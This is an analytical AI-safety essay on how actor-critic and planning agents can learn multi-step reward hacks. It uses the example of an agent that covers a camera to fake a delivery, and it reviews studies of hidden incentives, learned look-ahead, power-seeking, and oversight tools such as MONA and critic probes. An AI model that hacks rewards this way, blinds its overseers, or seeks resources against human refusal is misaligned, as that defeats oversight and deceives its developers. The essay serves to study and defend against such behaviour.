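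Real experience would correct an exploit that exists only in the learned model, because the agent would wait for the wall and no wall would appear. TD-MPC2 gets this correction continually, since it acts in its environment and trains on the results. But if the reward is flawed, the same experience teaches the system which exploits work. An agent's bad plans are therefore more likely to succeed if it keeps learning from the world than if it practises only in imagination.

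### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

If the recorded reward is the source of the trouble, designers might try to build good motives into a part of the system that training can't change. Yann LeCun (2022) has outlined an AI architecture that includes such a part. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The cost combines a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's immediate "discomfort" (such as from a low battery or the sight of a person in pain), with a trainable critic, which predicts future discomfort.

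LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this wouldn't make the system controllable. Most of his objection concerns the immutable cost. He argues that an agent that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger from its drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from power and resources.

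Byrnes then considers how designers might build in kindness. They could ask people to rate video frames for whether someone nearby is happy, train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. He sees two problems:

1. The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any that people rated. The agent might notice that it enjoys films of happy people, start making its own, and discover odd textures that the network rates extremely highly.
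2. The critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike anything in its experience. If it wrongly gives some strange plan a very low cost, the agent's search for good plans is likely to find that one.

His second problem is another case of the optimizer's curse, in which a world model generates the options. It may deserve more weight than he gives it, at least when plans are short. In a system with TD-MPC2's three-step plans and discount factor of 0.99, the fixed cost would directly determine about 3% of each total the planner compares, and the critic's estimate would determine the rest.

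A fixed cost therefore determines what the critic should learn, but not what the agent pursues before the critic has learned it. Suppose the designers get the fixed cost exactly right in the camera example, so that it counts a second box as a loss. The critic has never seen a covered camera and guesses that the covered state is worth 6. Preparing is worth 5, so the agent covers the camera. The correct cost affects the agent's first move only after the agent has covered the camera at least once and the critic has learned from the result. This delay is tolerable when the mistake is a second box, but not when the agent can make the mistake only once.

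The effect of the fixed part of the cost may also change, because in LeCun's design it gets the state of the world from the perception module or the world model. If those modules keep learning, the same internal signal can come to represent something else, and the unchanged cost then rewards a different situation.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture to address these problems. One of them is that the agent may choose plans that exploit the critic's mistakes. The reply observes that AI developers do the same thing when they expect a marvellous result from an unprecedented project, and concludes that even humans haven't solved the problem. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't give designers a solution they could build in.

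### Asking a predictor for advice

Another way to avoid building in the wrong goal is to build a system without any goal and ask it for predictions. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose such a system, called Scientist AI. One intended use is to help people build more capable AI more safely, a task they consider especially dangerous to give to agents. To keep the system from becoming an agent, they suggest training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world and asking it only counterfactual questions. For example, it could be asked what would happen if nobody read its answer, so that it has no way to make the answer come true by influencing the reader.

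These measures concern the predictor. A simple program around it can still turn the whole into an agent. Suppose a person types in a goal G, and the program repeats three steps. It lists the available actions, asks the predictor for the probability that G will come about after each one, and carries out the action with the highest probability. That probability is a Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=P(G\mid s,a)$$

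This holds when the reward is 1 if G comes about and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The predictor was trained only for accuracy, but in this program it has the same function as a critic trained on outcomes. The combined system also passes Ward and colleagues' test for acting on purpose, because if another action became equally certain to bring about G, the program would choose that action just as readily.

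The program needs a goal to determine what to predict, and it needs the comparison to favour one action over another. If a person reads the predictions and decides what to do, the person is the agent, like the farmer who listened to the forecaster. How much this helps depends on how carefully the person decides, and someone who approves every suggestion within a second adds little.

The wording of the question also matters. The predictor only has to make a prediction when asked "What happens if the actor covers the camera?", but when asked "Which action works best?" it has to compare the options itself, and nobody can see the alternatives it rejected. If the answer can be a whole plan, the optimizer's curse also applies.

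Like a critic's estimate, the predictor's answer depends on an assumption about who acts next. The accurate answer for covering the camera is 8 if the program keeps choosing and 4 if a careful person takes over. The program's question can state this assumption in a sentence that someone can read and correct, whereas a critic's assumption is hidden in its training data.

Unlike a critic, a predictor can also describe the outcome. A critic's output for covering the camera is only a score of 8. An overseer could ask the predictor how many boxes will be in the hole and what the camera will have recorded, and it would predict two boxes and no picture. This would help the overseer in MONA who foresees a high reward without understanding where it comes from. But she would still have to think of asking about the camera, and she wouldn't have time to ask if the program made thousands of decisions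 an hour.

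## Whether the critic or the actor acquires long-term aims of its own

A critic affects the world through the actor that follows its scores, much as a predictor does through the people who consult it. If the critic gives covering the camera a high score, the actor covers the camera. If training rewarded the critic for using this influence, it could learn to steer the actor as well as estimate where the actor's choices lead. The actor might also learn to predict what the critic would score highly, and keep planning after the developers remove the critic.

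### What a critic's training rewards

Most critics use temporal-difference learning, the one-step rule used in actor-critic methods. It moves the estimate V(s) towards the target r + γV(s'), and the gap between the two is the error. The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, but the algorithm treats the target as a fixed number.

Suppose the discount factor is 1, the critic values the start at 5 and the covered state at 8, and the actor covers the camera. The error is 0 + 8 − 5 = 3. An update that halves the error raises the start's value to 6.5 and leaves the covered state's value at 8.

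Lowering the estimate for the covered state would also shrink the error. An algorithm that followed the full gradient, including through the target, would change both estimates. An update of the same size would raise the start's estimate to 6.5 and lower the covered state's to 6.5. The error would then be zero, but the critic would be wrong about the covered state, where the actor still earns 8. The full gradient therefore pushes later estimates toward earlier ones, regardless of accuracy.

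Even then, the critic would only be adjusting its own estimates. Neither kind of update pushes it to avoid errors by making the world easier to predict. It could do that by scoring every first move except idling at 0, since the actor would then always idle for a reward of 1 and the critic would never make a mistake. But each update fits the estimates to a step that has already happened, without calculating how they change what the actor does next. This supports Demski's argument that training normally fits a predictor to the world without rewarding it for changing the world.

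Selecting between critics can favour those that steer their actors towards predictable behaviour, even when no single update favours steering. Suppose developers train ten critics, each with its own actor, and keep the critic with the smallest prediction error. A critic whose actor always idles makes no errors, while one whose actor attempts difficult deliveries makes some, so the developers would keep the one whose actor idles.

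### A test for myopia

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection has such effects. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't.

In their test for predictors, the learner guesses two random numbers that are zero on average and is scored by squared error. Guessing 0 for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. However, if the guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but removes all the error that the other number's variation would have caused later.

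Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the predictors often learned to give the wrong answer that made later questions easier.

The test for reinforcement learners is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent receives these rewards:

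| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, almost always did so. With population-based training added, agents in large populations often cooperated, even though each agent's own updates still ignored future rewards. They cooperated more often when selection was more frequent.

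To find the cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training in the outer loop with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so an outer loop that optimizes reward over several steps can make a myopic learner act for the future. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected agents on the reward from a single step. They think this happened because agents that cooperate now have usually just cooperated, so they tend to have a higher latest reward.

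Q-learning failed without any outer loop. With a discount factor of 0 and random actions a tenth of the time, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The count of three is from Krueger and colleagues and corrects the earlier figure of two, which came from the plots that Carlsmith reprints. The cause is the averaging effect described earlier. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. If the agent always repeated its previous action, defecting would average −0.5 and cooperating 0. In practice, the two estimates can therefore end up nearly equal.

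These agents did not need to care about the future to cooperate. Hubinger and a co-author argue in *Open Problems in Myopia* that myopic training is not sufficient for myopic cognition, and they describe how an agent could cooperate on purpose. An agent that maximizes its reward at each step, and knows that its earlier selves reason as it does, might conclude that if it cooperates, they probably did too.

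Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced failures in both tests to near the level without an outer loop, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak learner's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

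Developers choosing between critics can avoid part of this problem by scoring them all on the same fixed records, which none of the critics influenced.

### Estimates that confirm themselves

A critic can also influence its own training data without being selected to do so. Suppose its initial estimate for the prepared state is 0. Preparing scores 0 and idling scores 1, so the actor idles in every episode and receives the predicted reward of 1. The data therefore contain no prediction errors, and training never corrects the critic's estimate, even though preparing leads to a reward of 5.

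Acting on an overestimate usually corrects it, so the mistakes that remain are mostly underestimates. In this example, a little exploration corrects the mistake. If the actor picks its first move at random in one episode out of ten, it prepares about once in thirty episodes. After one delivery, an update halfway to 5 raises the estimate to 2.5, which beats idling. Exploration helps much less if the delivery requires ten correct steps in a row, or if the deployed system has stopped exploring.

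Some estimates can become true because the actor acts on them. Suppose the critic scores delivering two boxes at 0 because no one has tried it. An actor that finds the camera covered will then uncover it and deliver one box, so the covered state really is worth 4 under this actor. Here the mistake helps the designers, since the actor prepares.

An actor that never touches a box might seem to be avoiding boxes on purpose. One way to tell whether this is a habit or an aim is to change the consequences of its actions, let the system keep learning, and see whether its behavior changes. The idling actor would keep idling even if the reward for a delivery rose from 5 to 50.

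### One agent or two

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually there would run left if it learned that someone had moved the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

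They apply the definition to an actor and a critic in a task with a single step. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state and then the reward R. The critic supplies a score Q(A) for every action. The two components have different utilities:

$$U_{\text{actor}}=Q(A),\qquad U_{\text{critic}}=-\big(R-Q(A)\big)^2$$

If the experimenters change how actions affect the state, the critic's best scores change, because its utility compares the scores with the reward. The same change doesn't alter the actor's best choice if the critic's scores are held fixed. Kenton and colleagues' method therefore identifies two agents, an actor that follows the critic's scores and a critic that tries to make those scores accurate.

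Neither the actor's nor the critic's utility is the reward itself, but together they still pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram can hide this if it treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. The usual analysis of that diagram finds no incentive to control the state or the reward, which they call incorrect because the system is trying to influence both. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as a single agent maximizing reward does include this incentive.

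Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid summary of the one-step actor and critic. They count a simple model as a valid summary of a detailed one if corresponding changes to the two always lead to corresponding results. Their proof justifies the coarser diagram, which Kenton and colleagues had not proved legitimate.

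The camera example shows this if we treat the whole return as the reward for the first move. Suppose covering the camera now returns 3 instead of 8, and the developers retrain both parts. The critic lowers its score to 3, and the actor switches to preparing. A single agent that maximized the return would make the same change. When the critic learns from recorded rewards, the pair can therefore pursue those rewards even if the critic aims only for accuracy and the actor only for a high score.

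The proof covers one step and assumes that the actor and critic each respond as well as possible to the other, so it describes a system that can still learn. If the developers freeze the critic and covering the camera then starts to return 3, the critic still scores it at 8 and the actor keeps covering the camera, even though the reward has changed.

If the developers freeze both parts, the pair may not count as an agent at all. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, parts whose rules never respond to anything else can form an agent only in a trivial sense. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that the training process is an agent but the trained policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy won't adapt once training ends. This offers designers limited reassurance, because a frozen policy can still cover a camera, and if it plans ahead by itself, it can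 adapt to any change it observes.

Kenton and colleagues also give a condition under which incentive diagrams are reliable. The condition is that the rules generating every quantity except the agent's decisions must not change when other rules change. MONA's theorem uses such a diagram. A critic that developers keep fitting to outcomes breaks the condition, because its scores change whenever the effects of actions change. An overseer who never consults outcomes comes much closer to meeting it.

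### Planning inside the actor

Training can also give the actor foresight of its own. Suppose the critic scores the actor's moves in thousands of layouts, with the boxes, the hole and the camera in different places. Memorizing good moves won't help much in a new layout. An actor that works out where each move leads can predict the scores better, so training favours whatever internal calculation does this, and that calculation remains if the developers then remove the critic.

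Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, is a good test case because its training resembles this arrangement. During training, a search explores possible continuations and uses the network's value estimates to judge positions. The policy, which proposes moves, is then trained to match the weight the search gives each move in a position. The value estimates are trained on the results of games. So the policy is trained one move at a time on the output of a far-sighted search, and game results affect its training signal only through that search.

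Without any search, the policy still reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300 on the chess site Lichess, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the reason. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. Changing the activations on the squares of future moves also had unusually large effects on the move the network chose, so the network was using this information. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found look-ahead of up to seven moves, varying a lot between positions, and evidence that the network considers more than one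 line of play.

Networks can learn to plan even without a search to imitate. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a world model. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which squares it would later step onto and where it would push the boxes. These plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the experimenters made it wait five steps before acting.

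To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's activations so that it would plan the long route. The agent took the long route in 90–99% of levels when the edit concerned its own path and in 56–81% when the edit concerned a box's path, depending on the layer edited. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in 4–34% of levels.

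Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the internals of a similar Sokoban network and found part of its planning mechanism. Certain activations store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Connections between them encode how each action changes a position, forming part of a world model. Negative values at obstacles erase the last steps of a blocked route so that another can form.

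These results make it likely that an actor can learn foresight from a critic, but they don't show how often this happens. Sokoban is played on a small grid, and the agent's layers have the same layout as the board, which may make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning with a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Their agent also learned by ordinary reinforcement learning over whole episodes, and no published experiment seems to have trained an actor only on one-step scores, removed the critic, and looked for planning inside the actor.

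Language models provide some evidence about how a network prepares for later steps. They produce one token at a time, but ordinary training lets an error on a later token change the calculations made at earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations of why those earlier calculations help later. The model may store information that is useless for the current token, or the information that helps with the current token may also happen to help later. The paper reports that a model can learn to store information solely for later use when trained on artificial data. On natural language, the second explanation accounted for more, especially in small models, but storing information solely for later use mattered more as models grew.

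A network that plans doesn't always act on its plan. Sandmann and colleagues examined which move Leela's policy favoured at each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer-looking moves, even when a sacrifice led to checkmate. When the experimenters pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. In 97% of these puzzles, its value estimates had already rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy chose.

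The search would have put almost all its weight on the winning move, so the policy had developed a preference that was absent from its training signal. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the preference to sensible habits that fail in rare positions. Such a preference is far from a hidden aim, but it shows that an actor can diverge from a long-horizon critic and still be able to detect what the critic detects.

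### Short episodes and long aims

Developers might also give an actor long-term aims on purpose. In Carlsmith's example, a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit, because training on many year-long episodes would take too long. Carlsmith notes that the model might learn to care about the profit, or it might only learn to get good assessments. If it learns to care about the profit, the company has created an aim that extends beyond anything its training could check.

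He worries about this aim for two reasons. First, the model gets practice in reasoning about the distant future, and the length of the episode doesn't limit how far ahead it looks. Second, the assessments are vaguer than real results would be. An assessor may see that a plan looks profitable over three years but not whether it causes great harm to other people, so training can't separate a model that would avoid the harm from one that wouldn't. An outcome-trained critic has an advantage here only if the outcomes it learns from include the harm, which they don't when the camera is covered.

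Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year and asks a capable AI for each next step. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for its suggestion. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to invent them, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money. The AI then contributes to a long-term plan without having a long-term aim. Carlsmith thinks this is considerably safer than building an AI that wants the billion dollars. If the person's judgement fails, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is better than plans designed to take control.

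He concedes that others could fairly easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term optimizer, for example with the program that repeatedly queries a predictor for the action that best serves a goal. The conversion is easier if the actor has already learned to plan, because only the goal is missing.

The same gap limits MONA. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid multi-step hacks, and only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would provide. They add that hidden strategies probably have some disadvantages, so a myopic agent that gains nothing from them may score slightly lower by using them. This creates some training pressure against such strategies, but only if they appear during training and lower the scores there.

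### What developers can do with a separate critic

A separate critic has one output with a known meaning, so developers can examine it more easily than a plan spread across an actor's activations. The simplest test is to change one thing in a state, keep everything else the same, and see how the critic's estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes this test on an agent trained in the game Crafter, where survival depends on finding food and water. After enough training, the critic's estimates reflected how the game works, including that food and water matter more to an agent that needs them.

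In the camera example, developers could compare the critic's values for the same state with and without a sheet over the lens. A critic trained on recorded reward would value the covered state at 8 and the uncovered one at 5, a difference that the designers' intentions don't explain. This test requires developers to think of covering the camera, but they could also have a program alter each object in turn and list the largest changes in value. That would catch a hack the critic has learned, but not one missing from its training data, because its value for that state would be unreliable.

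Developers can also compare the critic's ranking with the actor's choices. In Leela, this comparison would have flagged nearly all of the missed puzzles described above. Recording every decision in which an actor does not choose the critic's top-ranked action would require few resources. This record could expose an actor with its own preferences, but not an actor and a critic that share the same flaw.

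Developers already freeze critics, though usually for reasons other than stopping hacks. They often leave a reward model unchanged while they train a chatbot against it, and offline methods that improve a policy once fit the critic only once. Freezing prevents refitting from carrying the actor's discoveries into the critic's scores, but it also leaves existing mistakes for the actor to find, as happened with the step scorers for mathematics. The effect also depends on when the critic is frozen. The actor keeps preparing if an overseer's value for covering the camera is frozen at 4, but an outcome-trained critic frozen after the hack has spread still values covering the camera at 8. No published experiment seems to have tested whether freezing the critic stops a multi-step hack from spreading.

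If the system consults its critic at run time, developers can replace the critic's values with the overseer's, and the actor will act on them from its next decision. If the actor has absorbed the old critic's foresight, developers have to retrain the actor. In the closest test, a MONA gridworld agent took about as long to unlearn blocking the camera as it takes to learn the task from scratch. That was a simple agent in a small grid, and a large network that has learned to plan towards the old scores may be harder to redirect.

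All of these measures work best if the critic is a separate network. In Leela, the value estimates and the policy come from two small output heads on top of the same layers. Training the policy could still change those layers after developers froze or replaced the value head, and deleting the value head would not remove the look-ahead.
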